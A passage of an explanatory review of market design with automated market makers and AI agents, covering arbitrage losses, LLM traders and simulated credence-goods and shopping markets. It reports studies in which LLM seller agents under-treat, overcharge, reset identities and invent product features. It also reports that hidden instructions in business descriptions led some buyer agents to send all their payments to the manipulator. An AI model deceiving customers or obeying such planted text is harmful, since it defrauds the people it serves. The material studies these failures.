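2. The pool's price moves gradually from the old market price to the new one, so it sells at about halfway between them. It therefore receives a fraction r/2 too little.
3. The loss is rV/4 × r/2, or r²V/8.

A fall in price causes the same loss, because the pool then pays too much for ether. The average of r² is the variance of the price change, so the pool loses, on average, a fraction of its value equal to that variance divided by 8. If the daily volatility is 5%, the variance is 0.0025, and the pool loses about 0.03% a day, or roughly 11% over a year. In the example, the formula gives $525, close to the actual $500 even though the price moved by more than 10%.

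The loss remains even if ether falls back to $2,000. The pool then holds exactly what it started with, so many depositors call such losses "impermanent", but the portfolio that sold at $2,205 and bought back at $2,000 has made a profit that the pool has not. Some newer pools let depositors offer their money only within a narrow range of prices. Each dollar then supports more trading, but the loss per dollar can be far higher while the price stays in that range.

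Arbitrageurs need to know only ether's current price on another exchange and don't have to predict its future price. Milionis and colleagues compare the pool to a market maker that is in a speed race but never tries to cancel its quotes. Because the losses depend on how much prices move, researchers can calculate them without guessing who is informed.

In practice, fees can more than cover the losses to arbitrageurs. Milionis and colleagues studied a large ether and USDC pool on the exchange Uniswap from August 2021 to July 2022. Depositors lost 6.2% because the price of ether fell, but after removing the effect of ether's price, fees exceeded these losses to arbitrageurs by about 8% a year. This figure excludes the cost of hedging against ether's price. Two of the four researchers work for or advise firms that invest in such exchanges, but the pool's trades are public and anyone can check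 them.

### Fees, speed and screening

Fees also reduce the losses themselves. An arbitrageur who has to pay a 0.3% fee won't trade until the pool's price is wrong by more than 0.3%, and by then the market price may have moved back. Ghasemlu (2026), in *Optimal Dynamic Fees for Automated Market Makers*, uses an approximate formula for the loss that remains:

loss rate = (v/8) / (1 + f√(2λ/v))

Here v is the daily variance, f is the fee, and λ is the number of blocks per day. A block is a batch of transactions that the blockchain processes together. Ethereum adds one about every 12 seconds, so λ is about 7,200, which gives the following daily losses.

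| Fee | Loss at 5% daily volatility | Loss at 10% daily volatility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031% | 0.125% |
| 0.05% | 0.014% | 0.078% |
| 0.3% | 0.004% | 0.027% |
| 1% | 0.001% | 0.010% |

Doubling the volatility makes the loss four times as large when there is no fee. With a 0.3% fee, the loss grows about sevenfold, because price moves exceed the fee much more often. Ghasemlu therefore proposes a fee that rises with volatility. The fee can't be too high, because a high fee drives away the uninformed traders whose payments cover the losses. In simulations, the variable fee always did at least as well as the best fixed fee, but the improvement was modest. If volatility never changed, a fixed fee would do just as well.

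A faster blockchain would also help by giving prices less time to go out of date. Adadurov and colleagues compare a market maker that updates its prices every second and accepts every order with one that updates every 12 seconds and refuses some informed orders. They ask what share of informed orders the slower one would have to refuse in order to match the faster one's performance. If price changes followed a bell curve, their average size would grow with the square root of time. The average one-second change would be 1/√12, or 29%, of the average 12-second change, so the slower market maker would have to refuse 71% of informed orders.

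Real prices behaved differently. Adadurov and colleagues compared four ether and USDC pools with prices on the exchange Binance from June to August 2026. The Binance price didn't change in 73% of seconds, and the average one-second change was only 15.5% of the average 12-second change. The slower market maker would therefore have to refuse at least 84.5% of informed orders. The pools also charged too little when the market was moving. People trading in the direction of the trend paid 11.1 basis points less than those trading against it, or about $11 less on a $10,000 trade.

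Few market makers could identify so many informed traders without also turning away ordinary ones, and a pool that is open to everyone can't refuse anyone. Screening also hurts those that have to accept all traders, because the refused traders go to them. Faster updates have drawbacks too. In earlier simulations by Adadurov and several colleagues, one-second updates increased the number of arbitrage trades by 535%, although a shorter delay should make each one less profitable. Other proposals are to auction off the right to profit from arbitrage and give the proceeds to depositors.

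### Language models in prediction markets

Language models can also trade, in addition to setting prices. In May 2026, the American brokerage Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. Researchers have mainly tested language-model traders in prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies roughly a 60% chance of the event.

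*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed four markets from the exchange Kalshi on the price of Bitcoin, the temperature in New York and American football. It gave three programs $1,000 for each market: a small language model (gpt-4.1-nano), a program that traded at random, and one that bought when a price fell well below its recent average and sold when it rose well above it.

| Program | Contracts traded | Total profit | Return | Profit per contract |
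|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 714 | $66.68 | 1.67% | 9.3 cents |
| Random trading | 83 | −$5.13 | −0.13% | −6.2 cents |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 2,077 | −$110.62 | −2.77% | −5.3 cents |

The language model lost over 20 times as much as random trading, but it also traded 25 times as many contracts, so it lost about as much per contract. Fees can't explain most of its loss, because the highest fee was 1.75 cents per contract. Arora and Malpani attribute large losses to contracts that the model still held when the outcome was known.

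The other traders' orders were recordings that didn't respond to the model, so informed opponents could not have targeted it. The most likely cause is poor forecasting. But a poor forecaster can still suffer something like the winner's curse. If the market price is 60 cents and a model estimates a 75% chance, the model may have found a bargain, or it may have missed something that other traders know. It should treat the price as evidence and move its estimate toward 60%.

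Four markets and one small model are too few to support firm conclusions. The simple rule made almost all of its profit in the Bitcoin market, so its success could easily have been luck.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can learn from other traders' actions. Each of the three traders in a market received part of the information, and together they had enough to answer a yes-or-no question with certainty. A trader could in principle work out what the others knew by watching the price. A formula set the prices and accepted every order, so none of the traders could lose out by being slow.

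Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with eight models, at four levels of difficulty. At the two easiest levels, the typical final price of the correct answer was nearly $1. It was 73 cents at the third level and 50 cents at the hardest, no better than a coin toss. The hardest level was based on a puzzle in which people have to work out whether their own faces are dirty from how others react. Human subjects also struggle with this kind of reasoning. Telling the models which conditions had led to good results in earlier markets didn't help.

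These markets give better evidence that traders can lose to their opponents. More capable models made more money, but a model of any given ability made less when grouped with more capable models. Galanis also cites Bossaerts and colleagues' study of real prediction markets, which found that informed traders were a small minority and the only ones to earn the profits that information should bring.

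In April 2026, Galanis repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better at the three easier levels but still failed at the hardest. The main difference at the hardest level was that more markets ended near 50 cents and fewer ended at a price strongly favoring the wrong answer.

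## Simulated markets where only the seller knows the quality

Unlike traders in a prediction market, who eventually find out whether the event happened, buyers of some services never learn whether they got what they needed. If a mechanic replaces a car's alternator and the car then starts, the owner can't tell whether a new fuse would have been enough. Economists call such services credence goods because buyers have to take the seller's word, even afterwards, for what they needed and how good the service was.

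The mechanic's diagnosis is hidden information. Fitting an unnecessary part, or charging for one that was never fitted, is moral hazard because it happens after the customer has committed. Adverse selection arises when garages differ in honesty. A garage that skips necessary work has lower costs and can charge less, so customers who choose by price tend to choose these garages.

Researchers have simulated markets in which language models act as both buyers and sellers, and only the sellers know the quality of the goods. The seller models often cheated when cheating was profitable, and the buyer models were poor at working out when it would be. Making sellers pay for bad results helped more reliably than letting buyers remember or rate sellers.

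### What theory predicts

Erlei and Meub's *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* uses an experiment that economists designed for people. Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer has a problem that is equally likely to be small or big, and gains 10 if it is solved. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. Each expert posts a whole-number price for each treatment. A customer can choose an expert or stay out of the market and receive 1.6. Only the expert learns the size of the problem, and a customer who chooses an expert must accept the treatment and pay.

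An expert can under-treat (give the cheap treatment for a big problem), over-treat (give the expensive one for a small problem) or overcharge (give the cheap one and bill for the expensive one). The theory assumes that experts care only about profit and are honest when cheating gains them nothing. The predicted prices then depend on the rules:

- **No rules.** Experts always give the cheap treatment and charge the expensive price, P. This solves half of the problems, so a customer expects to gain 5 − P and enters only if that is at least 1.6. The highest acceptable whole-number price is 3, which is also the lowest that leaves the expert a profit. The customer gains 2 on average and the expert gains 1.
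- **Verifiable treatment.** Customers can see which treatment they received, so the expert has to charge the price for that one. The expert will favor whichever treatment has the bigger markup, which is the price minus the cost. Prices of 3 and 7 give a markup of 1 on both, so the expert has no reason to cheat. The customer's problem is always solved for an average price of 5, a gain of 5.
- **Liability.** Experts must solve the problem but can still overcharge, so customers look only at the expensive price. Treatment costs 4 on average, and competition pushes the price down to 5. The customer again gains 5 and the expert 1.

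When customers can verify which treatment they received, unequal markups would drive them away. An expert with a bigger markup on the expensive treatment would give it to everyone, and customers would gain at most 3. If the cheap treatment had the bigger markup, they would gain at most 2.

### One visit

Erlei and Meub used GPT-5.1 for every expert and customer. They gave some experts no objective and told others to maximize their own payoff, to care only about fairness toward the customer, or to maximize the two sides' total payoff. All four experts in a market had the same objective, so the experiment does not test whether cheaters drive out honest competitors. They ran each combination of rule and objective 50 times.

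Without rules, most of these markets failed. Experts with no objective charged an average of 8 for the expensive treatment, and profit-seeking experts charged 7. Both groups planned to under-treat and overcharge at every opportunity, and neither attracted any customers. Staying away was sensible, since a customer who paid 8 for the cheap treatment would lose 3 on average. Only the experts who maximized the total payoff attracted customers, at prices so low that the experts lost money.

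The markets with verifiable treatment tested whether customers could infer an expert's incentives from the prices. Profit-seeking experts charged an average of 5 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the expensive one, a markup of 3 on each. In theory, they should have treated customers honestly, giving them an average gain of 3, but no customer came. Experts with no objective charged 4 and 7, a markup of 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, so they had a reason to give everyone the cheap one. Every customer came to them, even though that would leave customers with an average gain of 1, less than the 1.6 they could get by staying out.

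Erlei and Meub conclude that customers responded to whether prices were low and ignored what the markups revealed. The customers who accepted prices of 4 and 7 are good evidence for this. Those who refused prices of 5 and 9 may have been right to do so, because profit-seeking experts planned widespread cheating even when they gained nothing from it. At those prices, a customer would gain nothing on average from an expert who always gave the cheap treatment, and only 1 from an expert who always gave the expensive one.

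With liability, every customer went to an expert. Experts with no objective and profit-seeking experts both charged 8, well above the predicted 5. A price of 8 is the most a customer should accept, because it leaves a gain of 2. Liability therefore solved every customer's problem, but these experts took about two thirds of the benefit.

### Sixteen visits

Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets without liability. In some, customers could recognize experts from earlier rounds, while in others the experts' labels changed every round. Customers saw only their own history. In theory, recognition should make no difference when everyone knows which round is the last. Experts have no reason to protect their reputation in round 16, so customers expect cheating then whatever happens in round 15, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

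In practice, experts without a concern for customers soon cut their prices, and most customers then entered the market. The table compares these results with those of a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter with human participants.

| Market | Experts | Customers who entered | Big problems under-treated | Price paid | Earnings per customer | Earnings per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
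| No rules, anonymous | People | 73% | 73% | 5.35 | 1.21 | 2.36 |
| | GPT-5.1, no objective | 77% | 100% | 4.66 | 1.61 | 2.04 |
| | GPT-5.1, profit-seeking | 67% | 100% | 3.95 | 2.50 | 1.31 |
| No rules, recognizable | People | 85% | 64% | 5.80 | 0.94 | 2.65 |
| | GPT-5.1, no objective | 88% | 87% | 4.63 | 2.87 | 2.17 |
| | GPT-5.1, profit-seeking | 78% | 100% | 4.11 | 0.87 | 1.57 |
| Verifiable, anonymous | People | 88% | 53% | 5.19 | 2.18 | 1.96 |
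| | GPT-5.1, no objective | 99% | 100% | 2.70 | 1.33 | 0.69 |
| | GPT-5.1, profit-seeking | 89% | 97% | 2.67 | 1.93 | 0.54 |
| Verifiable, recognizable | People | 93% | 36% | 5.58 | 2.59 | 1.90 |
| | GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 99% | 2.89 | 2.91 | 0.87 |
| | GPT-5.1, profit-seeking | 100% | 100% | 2.86 | 2.29 | 0.85 |

Human experts cheated less when customers could verify the treatment, and even less when customers could also recognize the experts. GPT-5.1 under-treated almost everyone in nearly all of these markets. Its customers did little to discourage this because they concentrated on cheap experts. Experts with any customers averaged about three, compared with 1.5 in the human markets. The low prices compensated customers for some of the cheating.

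The earnings are less reliable than the cheating rates. With profit-seeking experts and no rules, customers earned 2.50 when experts were anonymous and 0.87 when they were recognizable. Most of this gap comes from the mix of problems, though Erlei and Meub count it among the cases where reputation harmed welfare. The experts under-treated every big problem in both markets, at similar prices, but the reported figures imply that about 69% of treated customers had small problems when experts were anonymous, compared with 48% when they were recognizable. With an even mix, customers would have earned about 1.24 with anonymous experts and 1.05 with recognizable ones, so recognition made little difference. Similar imbalances affect some of the other GPT-5.1 earnings. The human experts' earnings aren't directly comparable either, because people also had a fallback payment of 1.6 when they played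 the expert.

### An online shop with ratings

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, by Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a simulated market in which buyers learn a product's quality only after paying. Ten GPT-4o sellers and ten GPT-4o buyers traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. A seller that sold a low-quality product as a high-quality one made $6, compared with $4 for selling a real high-quality one, and the buyer lost $4.

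The study reports high rates of "manipulation intent", including 63.4% for resetting one's identity and 43.4% for cheating in the early rounds, but these figures describe answers to hypothetical questions, not what sellers did. In every round, the researchers asked each seller to choose between a dishonest option and an honest one, and kept the exchange out of the seller's memory. For the identity question, they told sellers that their "past fraudulent behavior" had earned them many bad reviews, even if they had never cheated, and asked if they would start again with a clean record. For the early-round question, they asked sellers whether they would sell low-quality goods while buyers knew nothing about them. When asked to imagine that the current round was the last, every seller chose to switch to low quality.

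The sellers acted more moderately. They reset their identities about 10.6 times in each run of 100 seller decisions, and 26.2% of the units they listed were low-quality products advertised as high-quality.

Lei and colleagues then let sellers attach a warranty to a product by staking $8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer who received a low-quality product could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the stake. A successful challenge turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, a cheating seller earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns when p is above one quarter.

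| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Falsely advertised products sold | 46 | 14 |
| Total seller profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Total buyer gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The comparison puts ratings at a disadvantage. Buyers had enough money to buy everything and did, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. A seller seeking only profit would have cheated every time and offered no warranty. The sellers in both markets were therefore more honest than their incentives required, and part of the warranty's effect may come from changing how they reasoned. Their written plans shifted from repairing bad ratings to choosing product quality and advertising truthfully.

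The researchers also posted messages about financial trouble in the sellers' chat. With warranties, false sales fell to zero after a message about higher platform fees and to 1 per run after a message about debt. After a message about a price war, false sales averaged 8.0 with warranties and 9.8 without, even though the platform fixed all prices, so no price war could take place. Each version had only five runs.

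### Agents that hire other agents

An agent can also be the product. For example, a planning agent that needs a contract summarized can find another agent to hire through standards such as Google's Agent2Agent, in which each agent publishes a card listing its skills. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) points out that the card describes how to call the agent but not how often its answers are right. Errors also build up when agents hire further agents. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final result is right only about 61% of the time.

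Mittal applies Akerlof's argument about used cars to AI agents. A reliable agent and an unreliable one can publish the same card, so the reliable one can't charge more. Careful testing and a better underlying model cost money but bring in no extra income, so providers stop paying for them or leave the market.

The analogy is weaker when sellers don't know their own quality. Akerlof's sellers know whether their cars are bad, but Mittal also says that many agents overstate their skills because they misjudge their own abilities. Good providers that can't tell how good they are have no reason to leave the market, although they would still have little reason to invest in reliability.

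Mittal proposes a "trust layer" on top of the existing standards, with three parts:

- Each agent publishes its measured success rate, with the test behind it, the version of the model and an expiry date.
- Buyers set tasks whose answers they already know, or rely on an outside tester whose results others can reproduce.
- The network keeps a record of past results and requires a new test when the provider changes the underlying model.

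These measures work if faking reliability costs more than it earns. Suppose buyers pay 5 for an agent they believe is reliable and 2 for one they believe is unreliable. If passing the test costs a reliable agent 1, it nets 4 by passing and 2 by not trying, so it takes the test. An unreliable agent skips it if passing would cost more than 3, for example because it would have to pay for many attempts.

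Mittal tested the idea only in a simulation without language models, where reliable agents were right 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%. Without the trust layer, the share of providers that invested in reliability fell from half to almost none. When faking reliability cost 1.5 times what it gained, 58% invested. The simulation assumes that buyers can check answers and that faking has this cost, so it illustrates the argument but is not evidence that the trust layer would work in a real network.

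### When people choose the AI system

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose between AI systems of unknown quality. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. For each decision, they could answer themselves or pick one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones.

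| Bad systems | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that a system with a high label is right | Extra coins earned per ten decisions with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 68% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 of 10 | 23% | 34% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

A correct answer earned 30 coins. The labels did not make people use AI more often, but they helped those who used it avoid bad systems. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. On that assumption, the labels made AI worth using when six of the ten systems were bad, but not when nine were, although many participants still used it in that case.

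Another 30 participants faced nine bad systems but also saw a score for the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good one with certainty. They used AI for only 57.7% of their decisions and lost an average of 147 coins by not using it for all of them. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. Buyers can therefore buy too little even when they have enough information to avoid bad purchases.

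### Liability

Liability had the clearest effect on participation. An earlier study by Erlei, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), found the same pattern. Every customer model entered the market, but experts mostly charged around 8 and overcharged unless instructed to care about equal payoffs.

Both simulations assume enforcement. A real customer has to prove that the expert failed, and Erlei and Meub note that this is often impossible for credence goods. The simulated experts could also solve every problem if they chose to. A real agent that does its best and still fails 15% of the time would have to include the cost of those failures in its price, and might refuse difficult jobs.

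### Verification and certification

Verification helps only if it covers what matters to the buyer and someone acts on the result. GPT-5.1's customers could see which treatment they received, but this did not help them choose experts with a reason to be honest.

*LLM eBay* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market for language models that sellers have adapted to particular writing styles. The platform verifies each seller's claim for buyers by having the model respond to hidden prompts and comparing the style of its text with the claim. It pays the seller more when the two agree. In simulations where 40% of sellers tried to misstate the style, the average error in their claims was 0.424 without verification, 0.147 with verification alone and 0.015 when payment also depended on accuracy. In a small trial with real models, buyers needed 8.5% fewer training steps than when they relied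 on sellers' claims, with a margin of error from 1.0% to 15.9%. The payment rule doesn't guarantee honesty, because a seller can still profit from a false claim if it attracts enough extra buyers to outweigh the penalty.

Certificates raise a similar problem for "skills", which are instruction files that agents can load for a task. In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) cite a benchmark in which 92 of 98 skills had no significant effect. They warn that authors can resubmit a rejected skill. If a useless skill has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, an author who submits it 14 times has a better than even chance of getting it certified, so a certifier has to count earlier attempts. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes that agents back their advertised skills with signed credentials. A signature identifies who vouched for a skill, but the buyer still depends on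 how well that party tested it.

### Reputation

Ratings work only if buyers use them and sellers can't easily escape them. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which one dishonest seller controlled up to nine of the 12 seller accounts. When an account's rating fell below 0.3 out of 1, the seller replaced the account with a new one that started at 0.8. With nine accounts, the dishonest seller earned 10% to 17% of all revenue, depending on which model did the buying.

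The buyers avoided most of the bad cars, but could have avoided more by using seller ratings consistently. Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings, while the dishonest accounts averaged 0.4 to 0.5. With six dishonest accounts, instructions to compare the price, description and rating cut the fraud's share of revenue by about 30%. Starting new accounts at a lower rating would make replacing an account less useful, but it would also make it harder for honest newcomers to find customers.

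Complaints are a noisy guide to honesty, because satisfied customers sometimes complain and misled ones may never notice. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, propose lowering a seller's rating by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the complaint rate, τ is the rate the platform forgives, r is the seller's current rating from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. With their values of τ = 0.075 and λ = 3.6, a seller with complaints from 7% of customers loses nothing. Above the forgiven rate, the same complaints cost a top-rated seller 4.6 times as much as one rated zero, because the researchers assume that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully. The platform can't measure that effect from complaints alone. In simulations, the rule protected buyers mainly by reducing the sales of low-rated sellers. The seller models became much more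 honest only when the system also prompted them, after their rating fell, to reconsider what they had been doing.

### Warranties

A warranty doesn't require a long history with the seller, so it can work in the last round and against a seller with a new identity. But the buyer has to recognize a false claim. In the online shop, buyers always discovered the quality after paying, and an $8 stake was enough if they challenged one false claim in four. If they could recognize and challenge only one in ten, the stake would have to exceed $20 to make cheating less profitable than honesty. For a credence good, whose quality the buyer may never learn, no affordable stake may be large enough. An honest seller would also have to tie up that money and might lose it to a mistaken challenge.

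### The seller agent's instructions

Yang and colleagues found that seller models told to be honest still invented product features at rates of 63% to 80% under competitive pressure. Changing the seller's goal worked better than telling it to be honest. GPT-5.1 experts told to care only about fairness under-treated at most 5% of big problems in the 16-round markets. Without rules, they earned less than the profit-seeking experts, so an owner would have reason to remove the instruction. With verifiable treatment, they earned more than the profit-seeking experts, at 0.85 versus 0.54 per round when experts were anonymous and 1.15 versus 0.85 when customers could recognize them. However, fair and profit-seeking experts never competed in the same market, so a fair expert might still lose customers to a cheaper rival that cheats.

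Publishing an agent's instructions could help with this. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, human experts who cared about their customers could outcompete selfish ones by handing their decisions to a language model and letting customers read its objective. When the objective was hidden, customers trusted the model less than a human expert. Outside the laboratory, customers would also need a way to confirm that the agent serving them follows the published objective.

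## Shopping agents and the sellers who write the listings

Sellers in most of the simulated markets could do little more than set a price and claim high or low quality. A seller in a real online shop also writes the title and description, chooses the photographs and can pay for a better place on the page. A shopping agent has to judge the product from this material. The seller knows the product's faults and can also learn by trial and error what makes the agent's language model pick one listing over another.

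Researchers have found in experiments that small changes to a listing can greatly affect what agents buy. Nobody seems to have measured how much money real shoppers lose this way.

### What an agent reads

A shopper might ask an agent for whitening toothpaste under $15. The agent searches one or more shops, reads the results as a screenshot or text, perhaps opens a few product pages, and then recommends a product or buys it.

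The text version of a search result can be very short. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, give the example of a Colgate toothpaste whose entry in their test shop has a long title, a price of $12.96, a rating of 4.7 and a review count of 47,933. Three yes-or-no tags show whether the placement is an advertisement ("sponsored"), whether the shop recommends the product ("overall pick") and whether stock is low. The entry does not directly show whether the toothpaste whitens teeth.

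The product page may have more detail, but opening it takes time and computing power. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a test of eight language models by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. The models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when their instructions were vague and inspecting details carried an artificial cost. For example, a $9 bag of coffee looks cheaper than a $15 bag until the agent learns that the first holds 500 grams and the second a kilogram. A seller who knows that agents skip the details can put a product's drawbacks there.

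### Why bad products can gain more from tuning

Suppose all backpacks of a certain type sell for $30. A sturdy one costs the seller $24 and is worth $45 to the buyer, while a flimsy one costs $12 and is worth $20. Half the sellers offer the sturdy kind and half offer the flimsy kind, and the buyer's agent can't tell them apart. If the agent chose at random, the buyer would gain $2.50 on average.

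Now suppose any seller can spend $800 testing different descriptions against the agent's model and gain 100 extra sales. The seller of sturdy backpacks would earn only $600 from those sales, so it doesn't run the tests. The seller of flimsy ones does, because it would earn $1,800. If a tuned listing sells twice as often as an untuned one, two thirds of the backpacks that agents buy are flimsy. The average backpack they buy is then worth $28.33, and the principal loses $1.67 on average.

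Sellers of flimsy backpacks can influence a shopping agent without lying. They might mention the pockets before the size because the model responds better to that order, and a ban on false claims wouldn't prevent this.

Sellers of bad products have the advantage here because they make more profit per sale, but repeat business can cancel that advantage. If every satisfied buyer came back for two more sturdy backpacks, each new customer would be worth $18 to the seller of the sturdy backpack, the same as to the seller of the bad one, and both would tune their listings. Agents could weaken this effect if they don't remember which sellers their users liked.

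The number of people using the same model also matters. In the example, only flimsy sellers tune when tuning brings in between 45 and 133 extra sales. Nobody tunes below that range. Above it, all sellers tune, and the agent's choices are again no worse than random. Selection is therefore worst when agents bring in enough business to make tuning worthwhile only for the sellers with the highest margins.

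### What changes an agent's choice

Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator) to measure what affects agents' purchases. An agent sees a page of eight products and buys one. The researchers varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and tags, and recorded between 3,756 and 3,953 choices for each of three models.

The table starts with a product that the agent would choose 10% of the time and shows how one change affects that figure. The last two rows apply the study's estimates to changes of a convenient size.

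| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

All three models reasonably preferred cheaper, better-rated products, but some effects were large enough to give sellers a strong motive to cheat. With GPT-4.1, a seller whose rating rose by 0.1 could raise its price by 67% without losing sales, so a $30 backpack could sell for about $50. The extra revenue could easily cover the cost of buying fake reviews.

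Position also had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when the product was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the second or third column of the top row. The top left corner gave only half of that increase. Moving a product from the second row to the first made up for roughly a doubling of its price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only about a 17% price increase with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

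The "sponsored" tag slightly reduced sales, which suggests that the models treat advertising as weak evidence against a product. Sellers may still gain from advertising because it can also buy a place in the top row. Low-stock warnings had little effect or reduced sales.

Besbes and colleagues also gave the models a text-only list. The order still mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favored the first entry, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the third. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. When the instructions also told them to prioritize price, they became much more sensitive to price and relied less on the "overall pick" tag. A shopper can therefore correct some of these tendencies with instructions, but probably not the preference for certain positions.

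These three models date from 2025. Besbes and colleagues found that agents have improved at simple tasks with one clearly best product, but their position preferences have changed from version to version without disappearing. The study has no human comparison group, and people also favor products near the top of a page or with a shop's endorsement.

### How much a seller gains by rewriting

To measure how much tuning a description helps a seller, Besbes and colleagues had an agent shop 200 times from a page of eight products, shuffling the products' positions each time. They picked one of the products that had made some sales and gave a second language model a screenshot, the product's features and every product's share of the purchases. The second model, told not to invent features, rewrote the product's description to appeal to the agent. The agent then shopped another 200 times.

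The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the average share on a page of eight is 12.5%, these are substantial gains for a single rewrite. They were very uneven, however. In three quarters of the combinations of product type and model, the change was not statistically significant. In the others, it could be huge:

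- a mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1
- an iPhone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash
- a pack of toilet paper gained 15.4 points with Claude Sonnet 4

Some of the statistically insignificant changes may have been real. With 200 trials before and after, chance alone can move a 12.5% share by about six points. A seller could privately run thousands of trials, try many descriptions and keep the best one, whereas testing a description on human shoppers means showing it to real customers.

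Besbes and colleagues chose the product at random, so their experiment measures how much a seller can gain from tuning a listing, but not which sellers would do it. The claim that tuning leads to worse purchases depends on the economic argument about profit margins. A good test would let sellers with different costs and product quality decide whether to pay for a rewritten listing.

Differences between models make tuning more expensive. In *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog*, Manic (2026) had three Claude models choose from the same 20 products 1,980 times, and they never agreed on a favorite. Besbes and colleagues also found that a model update can drastically reshuffle sales. A seller may therefore have to repeat its tests for each model and each update. The added cost doesn't necessarily protect shoppers, because in the backpack example it puts off the sellers of sturdy backpacks first.

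### Agents that can ask questions

An agent doesn't have to rely on the listing if it can ask the seller what the listing leaves out. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents exchange messages with agents for restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The menu isn't enough to find the right place, so the agent has to ask.

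A purchase has value only if it meets every requirement, and the researchers set that value at twice the average price of the items. If the flautas cost $11 on average, the right meal is worth $22. A customer who pays $10 for it gains $12, while one who pays $10 at a restaurant without live music loses $10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses.

Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with three simple ways to choose a business, as well as with the best possible result:

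- pick at random from those that sell the right items
- pick the cheapest of those that sell the right items
- pick at random from those that meet all the requirements

With an ordinary text search, agents using leading commercial models did better than the first two methods. The second method uses every price but no information about amenities, so the agents probably gained from asking questions. When a perfect search supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also beat the third method and came very close to the best possible result. These results suggest that conversation can reduce a seller's information advantage, at least when the seller answers truthfully.

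Showing the agents 100 search results instead of three reduced consumer welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

### The first offer wins

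The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some tests. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, choosing the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%.

An agent loses nothing by taking the first of several equal offers, so these percentages don't measure a loss. But the habit gives businesses a reason to compete on speed rather than on price and quality. A contractor with no other work can reply at once, and so can one that sends everyone the same offer without reading the request. If good contractors are busier, the first offer will tend to come from a worse contractor.

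Search position had much less effect than it did in ACES. Given three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, but the small model Qwen3-4B picked the third one 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors. The difference from ACES may be due to the shorter list, or to agents in this market talking to businesses before they buy.

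### False credentials and persuasion

Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses manipulate their descriptions. Some claimed awards they hadn't won, made up happy customers or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others hid instructions to the agent in theirs.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the more aggressive hidden instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. In response to hidden instructions, they often sent all of their payments to the manipulative business, and ordinary persuasion also increased what they paid it.

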